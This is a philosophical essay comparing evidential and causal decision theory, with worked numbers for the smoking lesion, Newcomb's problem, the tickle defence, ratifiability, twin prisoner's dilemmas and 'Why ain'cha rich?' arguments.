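| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Very ill | 90, of whom 36 die | 10, of whom 6 die |
| Mildly ill | 10, of whom 0 die | 90, of whom 9 die |
| Total | 100, of whom 36 die | 100, of whom 15 die |

The drug lowers the death rate from 60% to 40% among the very ill, and from 10% to 0% among the mildly ill. But a doctor who sees only the totals will find that 36% of treated patients die, compared with 15% of untreated ones. If every doctor withheld the drug for that reason, they would expect 15% of their patients to die, but 35% would. If they gave it to everyone, 20% would die. These patients don't follow any decision theory, and the error comes entirely from how doctors chose whom to treat.

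*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) gives a condition that would justify applying the population's figures to oneself in Newcomb's problem. In this problem, one box contains $1,000, and a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a second box only if he expects the person to take the second box alone. Neal separates the probabilities of an outside observer, who goes by past frequencies, from those of the person choosing. The two agree only if nothing the person knows about herself changes how likely she thinks it is that the prediction was right, given her choice. Neal also lets the organisers restrict who takes part, for instance to people who have read a book on decision theory, but they mustn't exclude everyone who would make one of the two choices.

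If we apply these conditions to the smoking lesion, a population made up entirely of EDT followers violates the condition on who may take part, because it has no smokers. The condition on self-knowledge makes the 0.8 figure doubtful for Eve even if she is the only EDT follower. She knows that her decision will come from a calculation that uses the same inputs whether or not she has the lesion, and most of the people in the data didn't decide that way.

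This defence may let Eve ignore too much evidence. Suppose everyone known to have gone over a certain cliff was drunk at the time and not following EDT. If Eve can dismiss smokers because they didn't choose as she does, why can't she dismiss these people too, and conclude that she has no evidence that jumping off the cliff is dangerous?

The drink explains why they went over the edge, but not what happened to them at the bottom. Eve is sober, so she would have to go over for some other reason. The lesion, by contrast, both influences whether people smoke and gives them cancer through a mechanism that doesn't involve smoking.

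The variant of the running example with no lesion, where smoking itself raises the risk of cancer from 20% to 80%, shows the difference. EDT again scores smoking at −70 and refraining at −20. If everyone follows it, everyone refrains, 200 of the 1,000 get cancer, and the average is −20, as they expected. With the lesion, the same figures and rule led to an average of −50. In both cases the old data came from people who weren't following EDT, but this mattered only in the lesion case.

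### Conditioning and intervening

Glymour and Meek (1994), in *Conditioning and Intervening*, give a general way to tell such cases apart, based on the difference between observing an event and intervening to bring it about. Wolfgang Schwarz illustrates this in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* with a substance whose users get a certain disease less often than other people. Perhaps the users are more careful about their health and exercise more. In a controlled trial, people take the substance because the experimenters pay them to, so taking it no longer indicates that they are careful. If exercise was the real cause of the lower disease rate, the correlation disappears.

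Under this test, Eve should keep the cliff data, because people whom experimenters pushed off at random would die as often as the drunks did. She should drop the 0.8, because if experimenters made people smoke at random, half of those people would have the lesion instead of 80%. She can learn from people who have never heard of EDT whenever the link between act and outcome would still hold under an intervention.

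But Eve can't tell from the figures for smoking and cancer alone whether it would. The figures would be the same whether a lesion causes both smoking and cancer or smoking causes cancer, so she has to know something about causes to tell which is true. Critics of EDT can fairly point out that its appeal lay partly in doing without causation. Its defenders can answer that EDT takes a person's probabilities as given, and that a person who copies them from a population that differs from her in a relevant way has made a mistake about evidence before she gets to the decision. Both are right, because bad inputs aren't a flaw in the formula, but a person needs causal knowledge to use it well.

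Glymour and Meek also concluded, as Stern reports in *Decision and Intervention*, that followers of CDT and EDT needn't disagree about any principle of rational choice. Instead, followers of CDT think that an intervention occurs when someone decides, and followers of EDT disagree. Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, takes up Glymour and Meek's idea that we should understand CDT in terms of interventions, and extends it to stranger cases with crystal balls and time travellers. On this view, if Eve regards her decision as an intervention, her chance of having the lesion is 50% whether or not she smokes. She then gets −40 for smoking and −50 for refraining, so she smokes.

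Schwarz doubts that interventions can serve all these purposes. In a causal model, an intervention requires a cause of the act that is independent of the act's other causes in the model. If those other causes fully determine whether Eve smokes, there is no such cause, yet she still faces a choice. And random electrical fluctuations in her muscles would count as interventions, even though she has no control over them.

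He also develops an objection of Stern's, which we can illustrate with two towns. In one, 90% of people have the lesion and 90% choose to smoke. In the other, both figures are 10%. Within each town, smoking and the lesion are independent. Eve thinks it equally likely that she lives in either. If she chooses to smoke, that is evidence that she lives in the first town, and her chance of having the lesion becomes

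0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

If she refrains, it becomes 0.18. With the payoffs of the running example, smoking scores −72 and refraining −18, so she refrains, even though she is sure that nobody's choice is connected to their lesion. If everyone in both towns reasoned this way, nobody would smoke, and the towns would differ only in how many people have the lesion.

The remedy is to calculate the value of smoking separately for each town, then average the results using the probabilities Eve gave the towns before she considered either act. The value of smoking then exceeds that of refraining by 10. Schwarz observes that this is more or less the version of CDT that David Lewis and Brian Skyrms had already proposed, and that it no longer needs the idea of an intervention.

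### A faulty problem or a faulty rule

Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking lesion problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. Demski concludes that it gives no good reason to prefer CDT. The population argument doesn't fully support these verdicts. The story is inconsistent if the carriers who smoke are EDT followers with the usual beliefs and payoffs, but it doesn't have to assume that they are. A lone EDT follower could live among people who smoke out of habit and not know that she differs from them. This situation is odd, and perhaps an unfair test, but it is consistent.

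The argument also doesn't show that EDT is wrong, because any rule gives poor results when its followers rely on false figures. A follower of CDT who had been wrongly told that cigarettes cause cancer would also give up smoking without any benefit. To show that EDT is wrong, a critic needs a case in which its followers have accurate beliefs, all follow it, and still get poor results.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case they call XOR blackmail. Eve, a homeowner who follows evidential decision theory, has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. He sends the letter only if she has no termites and would pay, or has termites and would refuse. Once the letter arrives, paying is a sure sign that the house has no termites,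 so Eve pays, even though paying has no effect on whether she has them.

Suppose 1,000 homeowners all follow EDT, and 100 of them have termites. All of them would pay if they got the letter, so the predictor writes to the 900 whose houses are sound and collects $900,000. Each of the 900 correctly believes that people who get the letter and pay have no termites. If all 1,000 were disposed to refuse, the same 100 houses would have termites, but the predictor would write only to their owners and collect nothing.

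Here the correlation persists even when everyone adopts EDT, and EDT agents still pay for good news they did not cause. Demski for some time considered this the main effective argument against EDT, but he adds that an EDT agent who chose a policy before any letter came would choose to refuse.

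## The evidential reply: agents who know their own reasons will smoke

According to the argument from general adoption, EDT does recommend that a person who believes the old lesion rates refrain from smoking, but the fault lies in the rates. Many evidentialists do not accept that EDT recommends this. Anyone deciding whether to smoke also knows something about herself, such as how much she wants a cigarette, and they argue that EDT recommends smoking once she takes this into account. If they are right, EDT never gave the bad advice to refrain, and nothing goes wrong when everybody adopts it.

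### The tickle defence

The lesion presumably gets people to smoke by giving them a craving. A person can usually tell whether she has a craving before she decides whether to smoke. If she has one, she already has evidence of the lesion, and lighting a cigarette adds nothing to that evidence.

Philosophers call this the tickle defence. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains it with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the chooser feels a tickle in her left little finger exactly when the million is in the box. Once she knows whether she feels the tickle, she learns nothing more about the box from her choice. The tickle screens off her choice from the contents of the box. In general, a fact X screens off A from B when learning A gives us no further information about B once we know X.

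The running example says that 80% of carriers smoke and 20% of other people do, but not why. Suppose a craving is responsible. It affects 90% of carriers and 10% of everyone else. Of the people who feel it, 87.5% smoke, and of those who don't, 12.5% smoke. The smoking rate among carriers is then 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.8, and among the others it is 0.1 × 0.875 + 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.2, as before. With 8,000 people instead of 1,000, to keep the numbers whole, the groups are these:

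| | Smokers | Smokers with the lesion | Non-smokers | Non-smokers with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craving | 3,500 | 3,150 (90%) | 500 | 450 (90%) |
| No craving | 500 | 50 (10%) | 3,500 | 350 (10%) |
| Total | 4,000 | 3,200 (80%) | 4,000 | 800 (20%) |

The bottom row contains the familiar 80% and 20%. But among people with the craving, smokers and non-smokers have the lesion equally often, and the same is true among people without it. The overall gap arises because most smokers have the craving and most non-smokers don't. If Eve, our follower of EDT, has the craving and refrains, she becomes like the 500 non-smokers who wanted a cigarette and resisted, not the 3,500 who never wanted one. Of those 500, 450 have the lesion.

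With the craving, her scores are

E(U | smoke, craving) = 0.9 × (−90) + 0.1 × 10 = −80

E(U | refrain, craving) = 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 0 = −90,

and without it they are

E(U | smoke, no craving) = 0.1 × (−90) + 0.9 × 10 = 0

E(U | refrain, no craving) = 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 0 = −10.

She smokes either way, and so does everyone else who follows EDT. Half of them average −80 and half average 0, so the overall average is −40, the same as for a population of CDT followers. The lesion rates they relied on, 90% among people with the craving and 10% among people without it, also stay accurate, because nobody's choice changes who has the craving. EDT therefore passes both the accuracy test and the collective test, which it failed with the old rates.

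A forum post, *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?*, makes a similar point about motives. Abstaining from smoking because one can't stand tobacco is good news, but abstaining to avoid cancer is neutral, since people who give up a habit they enjoy do just as badly as lifelong smokers. The post doesn't extend this to Newcomb's problem. An accurate predictor foresees the choice whatever the motive, so taking one box is always good news.

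For the defence to work, the craving must account for nearly all of the lesion's influence on smoking, though not quite all of it. Suppose the lesion has some further influence, so that among people with the craving, 90% of carriers and 80% of non-carriers smoke. The chance of having the lesion is then about 91% for those who smoke and 82% for those who refrain. This gap of 9 points lowers the expected value of smoking by 9, which is less than the 10 that the pleasure adds, so Eve still smokes. But if 95% of carriers smoked, the gap would be 22 points and she would refrain.

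Neal finds the defence "perhaps too clever". Nearly everyone thinks the person should smoke, and he doubts this is because they have worked out what a craving would reveal. He suspects that people apply CDT intuitively and that the tickle defence is an attempt to remove causation from their reasoning afterwards. He may be right about how people reach this verdict, but EDT could still agree with it.

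### Eells's extension to beliefs and desires

Someone might have the lesion without feeling anything she would call a craving. Perhaps it makes cigarettes a little more appealing to her, or health warnings less persuasive. Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that she doesn't need a recognisable symptom as long as she knows what she believes and wants. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) sets out Eells's argument using a smoking case. Let L be the fact that she has the lesion, and let T be a full description of her beliefs and desires.

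1. The lesion can lead a rational person to smoke only by giving her beliefs and desires that make smoking the best act.
2. So among people with the same beliefs and desires, carriers are no more likely to smoke than anyone else: P(smoke | T and L) = P(smoke | T and not L).
3. She knows T, so her probabilities already take it into account. For her, P(smoke | L) = P(smoke | not L).
4. Independence works in both directions, so P(L | smoke) = P(L | refrain).
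5. Smoking is connected to cancer only through the lesion, so for her it is no evidence of cancer either, and EDT tells her to smoke.

Philosophers call T a metatickle. Given her desires, she is equally likely to have the lesion whether or not she smokes, so smoking's expected utility is 10 higher. She doesn't need to know how likely the lesion is or which of her desires it produced.

Step 4 has a problem if she can already predict her choice. Suppose she knows her beliefs and desires, knows that she follows EDT, and has worked out what EDT recommends. She is then certain that she will smoke, so she assigns refraining probability zero, and P(L | refrain) is undefined. The argument works best for someone who knows her beliefs and desires but hasn't yet worked out what EDT recommends.

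Huttegger complains that Eells's basic argument doesn't explain where these beliefs and desires come from, or whether the agent starts with them or ends up with them. In one of Eells's more detailed versions, the agent calculates, leans towards an act, treats her leaning as new evidence and calculates again, until nothing changes. Eells thought this process would eventually remove any connection between an act and a state that the act doesn't influence.

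The philosopher Brian Skyrms built a mathematical model of deliberation in which the probability of choosing an act rises as long as that act has the higher expected utility. According to Huttegger, Skyrms showed that such deliberation doesn't reliably bring EDT and CDT together. Huttegger changes one assumption and gets them to agree in Newcomb's problem. In his account, they still conflict only when a person expects not to be fully effective as an agent. Khan finds that the agreement in Newcomb's problem doesn't depend on exactly how the new information enters the deliberation, but that in some other problems it does.

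Even if deliberation removes the connection, it may do so too late. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, imagines a man in a cinema who wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. When there is popcorn, and only then, a signal flashes on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice. He thinks he is so suggestible that he will go for popcorn only if the signal has influenced him. Going would therefore be a nearly certain sign that there is popcorn, so EDT recommends going. This makes him more confident that he will go, and therefore that there is popcorn, and each new calculation confirms the last. By the end his act may give him no further evidence about the popcorn, but only because his deliberation has already convinced him that it is there.

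This can't happen in the smoking lesion, because smoking is better by 10 whatever the chance of the lesion. Once smoking and the lesion are independent, it doesn't matter whether the agent estimates her risk accurately. Accuracy does matter in the cinema, since going to the lobby is worthwhile only if there is popcorn. The belief that misleads the man would also fail the accuracy test. If everyone in the audience followed EDT with his figures, they would all go to the lobby every night, and their going would no longer be a sign of anything.

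### Jeffrey's ratifiable acts

Richard Jeffrey wanted to avoid the mistake without relying on common causes. He distinguished the final decision to do something from the act itself, since a person can decide to smoke and then fail to, perhaps because a truck hits her on the way to the shop. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best on the supposition that one has finally decided to perform it. In symbols adapted from Sobel, let a* be the decision to do a. Then a is ratifiable if, for every alternative b,

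E(U | a and a*) ≥ E(U | b and a*).

To apply this to the running example, suppose Eve has only the old lesion rates. Suppose also that the lesion affects what people decide but not whether they carry out their decisions. If she has decided to smoke, her chance of having the lesion is 0.8, whatever she then does. If she has decided to refrain, it is 0.2. The scores are these:

| Supposed decision | Smoke | Refrain |
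|---|---|---|
| To smoke | −70 | −80 |
| To refrain | −10 | −20 |

Smoking scores higher than refraining in both rows, so smoking is ratifiable and refraining is not. EDT originally compared the −70 in the first row with the −20 in the second. Jeffrey's test compares only scores within a row, so the bad news that comes with a decision counts equally against both acts.

Sometimes no act is ratifiable. In a problem called Death in Damascus, which Khan discusses, a woman must either stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has already gone to whichever city he predicts she will be in. Surviving is worth 10 and fleeing costs 1. If she has decided to stay, Death is probably in Damascus, so fleeing looks better (9 versus 0). If she has decided to flee, he is probably in Aleppo, so staying looks better (10 versus −1). Neither act is therefore ratifiable.

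The test can also pick the wrong act if whatever stops an agent from carrying out a decision is informative. Jeffrey learned of such a case from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Each of two prisoners expects the other to decide as he does, and anything that stopped one from confessing after he had decided to would probably stop the other too. If a prisoner supposes that he has decided to confess, failing to confess would still be a sign that the other will stay silent. Staying silent is therefore the ratifiable act, although Jeffrey was sure that each should confess. Jeffrey had defended the test in 1981 but withdrew his support while finishing the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983).

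Sobel finds van Fraassen's case far-fetched, since a stroke or a truck is unlikely to hit both prisoners at once, and he thinks his own popcorn case is more natural. If the man has decided to go, he is nearly sure that there is popcorn, so going is ratifiable. If he has decided not to go and then finds himself on the way to the lobby, he will conclude that the signal is working on him, so not going isn't ratifiable. Under the test, he should therefore go, even though before he decides he is nearly sure that there is no popcorn.

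Sobel also notes that Jeffrey was revising EDT, not defending it. In the smoking lesion with the old rates, EDT recommends refraining, while the ratifiability test recommends smoking. A population that chooses only ratifiable acts would do well in the running example, but it would not be following EDT.

### Ahmed's argument from the reason for refraining

Ahmed defends EDT in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). According to Neal, Ahmed thinks a person facing the smoking lesion should clearly smoke. He therefore agrees with EDT's critics on this point and disagrees only about what EDT implies. He endorses the tickle defence, but also remarks that a person who can sense whether she has the tickle isn't in a real smoking lesion case. If so, the example doesn't refute EDT, but it also no longer helps us choose between EDT and CDT.

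*Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on the relevant chapter, identifies two assumptions in the defence. One is that the lesion works by causing a desire to smoke. It might instead affect whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking, as in another of van Fraassen's suggestions. Ahmed replies that the person can then choose only whether to try to smoke. Smoking may be a sign of the lesion, but trying to smoke isn't, so under EDT she should try. The commentary accepts this answer.

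The other assumption is that people know their own desires, and the commentary disputes that rationality requires this. Under EDT, a rational person chooses the act with the highest expected utility given her actual beliefs and desires, and she could always do that without being able to report any of them. Ahmed suggests that deliberation would supply this knowledge, since someone who finds herself deciding to smoke learns that she wants to. The commentary objects that the knowledge comes too late. While she is still undecided, smoking remains bad news. Once she is certain that she will smoke, she has already decided, and the expected utility of refraining is undefined.

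Ahmed also has an argument that requires less self-knowledge, because the agent needs to know only why she would refrain. The commentary presents it as a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that EDT tells her to refrain. She knows that smoking would be worse news than refraining.
2. She also knows that if she refrains, this will be her reason.
3. So if she refrains, she learns only that she acts on news of this kind. That may show that she is inclined to follow EDT, but it tells her nothing about the lesion.
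4. Smoking is therefore irrelevant to whether she has the lesion, which contradicts step 1.

The commentary leaves open whether this works. The move from step 3 to step 4 looks too quick, but it holds if both acts are possible. Smoking can't be a bad sign if refraining is uninformative, because her present probability of having the lesion is a weighted average of the probability if she smokes and the probability if she refrains. Suppose her present probability is 50%. If it would stay at 50% when she refrains, it must also be 50% when she smokes.

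Steps 1 and 2 still fail for an agent who cannot observe her own desires, like the one the commentary describes. Step 3 also assumes that being inclined to follow EDT is unrelated to having the lesion, an assumption that Neal's case drops.

### A lesion that affects the decision rule

Neal imagines a population in which everyone once believed, mistakenly, that smoking and cancer were correlated but that neither caused the other. Everyone wanted to smoke, but they wanted to avoid cancer much more. Some smoked and some didn't. Researchers later found that smoking and cancer had become correlated. When they randomly assigned people to smoke or not, cancer rates didn't differ between the groups, so smoking wasn't the cause. Interviews showed that smokers and non-smokers had the same beliefs and desires about smoking. Neal concludes that something must affect both cancer risk and the rule people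 use to make decisions. People with the lesion tend to use a rule, such as CDT, that recommends smoking.

The tickle defence doesn't work here because there is no craving to notice. Eells's extension doesn't work either, because everyone has the same relevant beliefs and desires, so knowing them doesn't help anyone work out whether she has the lesion.

The running example fits this story if 80% of carriers follow CDT and the rest follow EDT, with the proportions reversed among non-carriers. Given the old lesion rates, the EDT followers refrain and the CDT followers smoke. Of every 1,000 people, 500 smoke, and 400 of those have the lesion, so the rates the EDT followers relied on remain accurate. Yet each EDT follower has given up a pleasure worth 10 without reducing her risk.

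Eells and Ahmed considered this possibility and rejected it. Ahmed argues that a lesion that causes smoking must also cause it in people who have never heard of the lesion. EDT and CDT give those people the same advice, so the lesion can't be working through their choice of rule. Neal accepts this for the population Ahmed has in mind, but finds it easy to imagine one where everybody knows the facts.

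Eells objects that rational people would all use the same decision rule. He says a common cause can affect a rational person's probabilities and desires, but not her choice of rule. In a passage that Khan quotes, he adds that whatever makes a person rational, such as training or genetic make-up, will have an "overwhelming" influence compared with the common cause.

Neal answers that this requires much more than a generally rational disposition. Everyone in the population must have worked out, without mistake, whether EDT, CDT or some other theory is right. The history of Newcomb's problem suggests that people don't meet this condition, since whichever side is right, many people on the other side have thought carefully about the question and stayed wrong for decades. He adds that if perfect rationality did remove every difference between EDT and CDT, the perfectly rational version of the case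 would be uninteresting.

Neal himself thinks one should smoke. He admits that deciding to smoke should lead a person to expect cancer, and that EDT therefore seems to tell her to refrain. But he compares her to someone who notices that people she considers rational get cancer more often than people she considers irrational. He doubts that it even makes sense for that person to think she could avoid cancer by doing something she considers irrational. Since the would-be smoker knows that smoking doesn't cause the lesion, she has no good reason to change her mind.

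Neal is less confident about what the smoker can say to the non-smokers. In the usual version, she can tell them that they could have done better. Here, she thinks they lack the clear-headedness that tends to come with the lesion, so they could have done better only through an unusual effort. Neal calls these judgements intuitive and allows that an evidentialist might prefer not to smoke. That evidentialist would then have to explain why she would smoke when the lesion works through desire but not when it works through the decision rule.

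Neal declines to speculate about whether EDT might recommend smoking in his case. One argument that it does treats the rule itself as a tickle. Suppose Eve knows that she follows EDT. In the version with numbers, her chance of having the lesion is then 0.2 whether she smokes or not, so smoking scores 0.2 × (−90) + 0.8 × 10 = −10 and refraining scores −20, and she smokes. But if all the EDT followers know that they follow EDT, they all smoke, as do the CDT followers, and nobody refrains. The correlation in Neal's story therefore exists only if some people don't take their own rule into account.

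That supposition isn't absurd. Someone who has gone back and forth between the two theories may not know which one she follows until she acts, and in Neal's version she gets no information about this beforehand. The defence now requires her to know her cravings, beliefs and desires, and also to know her way of choosing before she has decided. Few people who have thought hard about Newcomb's problem could honestly claim to have known their own way of choosing at every stage.

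The case also makes it harder to say what it would mean for everyone to follow EDT. In Neal's world, the lesion inclines 400 of the 500 carriers towards CDT, so they would have to adopt EDT despite it. If they did, following EDT would no longer be a sign of good health, because half of those who followed it would be carriers. Anyone who knew this would put her chance of having the lesion at 50% whether she smoked or not, and would smoke. But if she kept using the old rates, she would refrain along with everyone else.

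A shared rule therefore removes the special difficulty in Neal's case, provided people know that they share it. Eells assumed such a population when he said that rational people would all use the same rule. Neal objects that real people don't agree on a rule, even after much careful thought.

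## The causal reply: a correct rule need not recommend itself

Followers of CDT don't need to ask what the smoker knows about her cravings, desires or decision rule to explain why she should smoke. Smoking doesn't cause the lesion, so it adds 10 to her utility whatever her risk. In the running example, their rule also passes all three tests: the share of carriers stays the same when everyone smokes, a follower gains nothing by switching to another rule, and a population that smokes does better than one that refrains.

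Causal decision theorists hold that an act is rational if the agent can expect it to bring about more of what she values than her other options would, given how things already stand. They don't justify this rule by its followers' record. People who choose such acts will often do well, but how well also depends on circumstances they didn't choose. Whether we judge the rule by what its acts bring about or by how its followers fare makes no difference in the smoking lesion, but it makes a large difference when someone has responded to the way a person chooses before she makes her choice.

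### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a chooser can take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected him to take only that box, and nothing if she expected him to take both. Suppose she is right 99% of the time.

Treat dollars as utility and leave the tickle defence aside. For Eve, who follows EDT, the scores are

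E(U | one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

E(U | both boxes) = 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000,

so she takes one box. Yudkowsky and Soares call their follower of CDT Carl. He starts from the probability p that the million is already in the box, which his choice can't change:

E(U(one box)) = 1,000,000p

E(U(both boxes)) = 1,000,000p + 1,000.

He takes both boxes whatever p is. A thousand people like Carl will average $11,000, and a thousand people like Eve will average $990,000.

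Carl knows how he chooses, so he correctly puts p at about 1% and expects to leave with about $11,000. That estimate stays true if everyone follows CDT, so CDT passes the accuracy test. We therefore can't excuse his poor result by blaming false figures, as EDT's defenders did for universal refraining.

Newcomb's problem closely resembles the smoking lesion. In both, something the act can't affect settles whether the agent gets the large prize, and the agent then decides whether to accept a small sure gain. Yudkowsky and Soares show a difference by offering Carl two binding commitments, one to take a single box, which takes effect before the predictor makes her prediction, and one to refuse to smoke, which takes effect before any cancer spreads. Carl would gladly accept the first because it causes the predictor to fill the box, but he would turn down the second because it doesn't improve his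 chance of survival.

### Why a follower of CDT would switch rules

Suppose Carl learns on Monday that a predictor will study him on Tuesday and offer him the boxes on Wednesday. If he can change how he makes decisions so that he will take only one box, the change will cause the predictor to expect that. By his own causal calculation, the change is worth $990,000 − $11,000 = $979,000. If the predictor had studied him on Sunday, the change would come too late to affect her prediction and would cost him $1,000.

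The rule he should adopt on Monday is therefore to take one box when the prediction rests on what he is like after the switch, and both when it rests on what he was like before. On Wednesday he might face two pairs of boxes from equally accurate predictors and treat them differently only because one predictor did her research a few days earlier. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as CDT advising an agent to abandon CDT in future dilemmas but keep using it in ongoing ones. CDT fails the self-endorsement test here because its follower calculates that another rule would serve him better.

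The ability to commit in advance doesn't always help a follower of CDT. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, considers a predictor who makes her prediction before the chooser is born. A chooser who follows CDT could never have influenced that prediction, so even with a perfect ability to bind himself he takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

In another sense CDT is more consistent over time than EDT. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, proposes that new evidence should not change a person's desires in a way she can foresee. In his example, Mary faces a small version of Newcomb's problem, with $1 in one box and either $10 or nothing in the other, and a predictor who is right 90% of the time. If she follows EDT, she rates taking one box at 9 and taking both at 2. But she knows that if she saw inside the boxes, she would rate taking both 1 higher than taking one, whether she saw $10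 or nothing. If she follows CDT, she already rates taking both 1 higher before she looks, so looking would not change her preference.

Arntzenius compares this to taking advice from a friend who shares one's values and knows more. Mary's later self is such a friend, but under EDT Mary rejects the advice even though she already knows what it is. Yudkowsky and Soares add that when the boxes are transparent, a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold.

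Carl can satisfy this principle and still want to change his rule. On Monday he already thinks that taking both boxes on Wednesday will be the better act, but he would rather be disposed to take only one, because his disposition affects the prediction and his act on Wednesday does not.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy

The predictor in Newcomb's problem seems far-fetched, but another person who thinks alike can play the same part. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent and her psychological twin, who sit in separate rooms and reason in the same way. Each can cooperate or defect, and neither can influence the other. The agent's winnings are these:

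| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Defecting is better by $1,000 in each column, so a follower of CDT defects. Her twin does the same, and each gets $1,000 instead of the million they would have received if both had cooperated. If we relabel the columns "box full" and "box empty", and the rows "one box" and "both boxes", we get the table for Newcomb's problem. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out this equivalence in 1979.

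The twin needn't be a perfect copy. Suppose the twin makes the same choice as the agent with probability q, whichever choice that is. The conditional expected utility of cooperating is then 1,000,000q, and that of defecting is 1,000q + 1,001,000(1 − q). Cooperating therefore scores higher under EDT whenever q is above 0.5005. At these stakes, the two rules recommend different choices even if the twin matches the agent only slightly more often than chance, provided the agent has no further self-knowledge that screens off her choice from her twin's.

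Two CDT followers pass the accuracy test, because each correctly expects the other to defect, but they fail the collective test. Whether they pass the self-endorsement test depends on when one of them is offered the chance to change her rule. If the offer comes after the copying, she can change only her own rule, and she will keep CDT because a rule that made her cooperate would cost her $1,000. If it comes before the copying, the copy will inherit her new rule, so she will give up CDT.

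Yudkowsky and Soares also describe ten people who each receive $1,000,000 if all ten pay $1,000 to vote. If they all know that everyone follows CDT, none of them will vote unless they already expect the other nine to. This is Whiff and Poof's problem on a larger scale. Staying at home is each person's best reply to others who stay at home, so CDT does not move the group to the better outcome.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

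People who take one box often ask those who take both why they aren't rich if they are so smart. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis replies that those who take both never had a choice about the million. It was already unavailable when they chose, because the riches were "reserved for the irrational". Gibbard and Harper had likewise concluded that a good enough predictor who rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich.

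Causal decision theorists want to compare people in the same position. Among people whose opaque box is empty, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more than those who take only the opaque box, and the same is true among people whose opaque box is full. On the causal view, as *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) presents it, evidentialists just tend to start in better situations.

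Lewis hoped both sides would accept this moral, but found that they did not. He imagined a predictor who announces that from now on she will reward whichever choice EDT counts as irrational. Suppose that choice is taking one box. People who take one box will then almost always find the million, and people who take both almost never will. But with those probabilities, EDT recommends taking one box, so that choice is not irrational. The same contradiction arises if we suppose that the irrational choice is taking both. Nobody can openly reward what evidentialists call irrational, because promising a large reward for a choice makes it rational by their standard. Evidentialists can therefore keep treating the money as evidence of good sense, and followers of CDT can keep denying that it is. Lewis, who would take both boxes, called this a standoff.

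Meacham finds the causal answer unsatisfying because it shows only that the position is consistent. Causal theorists argue more effectively from cases in which EDT's followers end up poor. Gibbard and Harper make both boxes transparent. EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes when the agent can see the contents, so the predictor nearly always leaves the large box empty for followers of either theory. People who would take only the large box whatever they saw nearly always find the million.

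Meacham also discusses a betting case from Arntzenius in which EDT and CDT disagree. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. EDT recommends the Red Sox whichever she hears, since winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. A follower of EDT can therefore expect to lose $7 over the ten games. A follower of CDT ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees every time and can expect to win $7.

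An evidentialist could escape both losses by binding herself early, before she sees the boxes or hears from the predictor. Some philosophers hold that a bad result doesn't count against a rule if it happens only to people who can't bind themselves. Meacham points out that this principle would rescue EDT but not CDT, because of the prediction made before birth. But he rejects the principle, and without it the taunt doesn't support EDT over CDT, though it may still be a reason to be unhappy with both.

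*Richness and rationality* also argues that the taunt doesn't settle whether CDT is adequate. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, suggests that the sign of rationality is the wealth a person creates, not the wealth she ends up with. Carl's $1,000 would then count in his favor because he added it himself, but this won't persuade anyone who thinks the million is what matters.

### A case in which EDT buys better news

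Lewis accused EDT of an irrational policy of managing the news. Isaacs and Levinstein agree, but they think Newcomb's problem is poor evidence for the charge because someone can take one box for reasons unrelated to good news. FDT, for example, also recommends taking one box, but because the prediction depends on the output of the chooser's procedure. Isaacs and Levinstein offer a case of their own.

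John's captors toss a fair coin in private. They will release him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. He first waits in a cell for two rounds. In each round a light flashes, and its colour matches the coin 90% of the time, red for tails and green for heads. If he sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later flash is also red. The captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he does the same thing whenever he sees red.

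Isaacs and Levinstein work this out as a probability for John, but it is easier to follow as a count of 1,000 prisoners, 500 for each side of the coin:

| | Nobody pays | Everyone pays on seeing red |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners who face torture | 500 | 500 |
| Red flashes, coin tails | 900 | 945 |
| Red flashes, coin heads | 100 | 145 |
| Share of red flashes that go with torture | 90% | 86.7% |
| Total payments | $0 | $1,090 |

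Paying doesn't change how many prisoners face torture, but it produces 45 extra red flashes on each side of the coin. A red flash becomes slightly weaker evidence of torture, because more of them happen to people whom the captors will release. For John, who sees a red light, paying therefore lowers his chance of torture under EDT from 90% to 86.7%. Since he does the same thing at every red flash, he expects paying to cost him about $1.92 over the two rounds. He will pay if avoiding torture is worth more than about $58 to him.

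Some philosophers would dispute the calculation because they think John learns only that he sees red at least once, in which case paying brings no good news. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this objection by making one flash bright and the other dim, in random order, so that John never has the same experience twice. They also concede that requiring him to choose only ratifiable acts would plausibly change the advice, though the advice would then not come from EDT. The tickle defence doesn't help, because the news comes from what John does and not from any urge he might notice beforehand.

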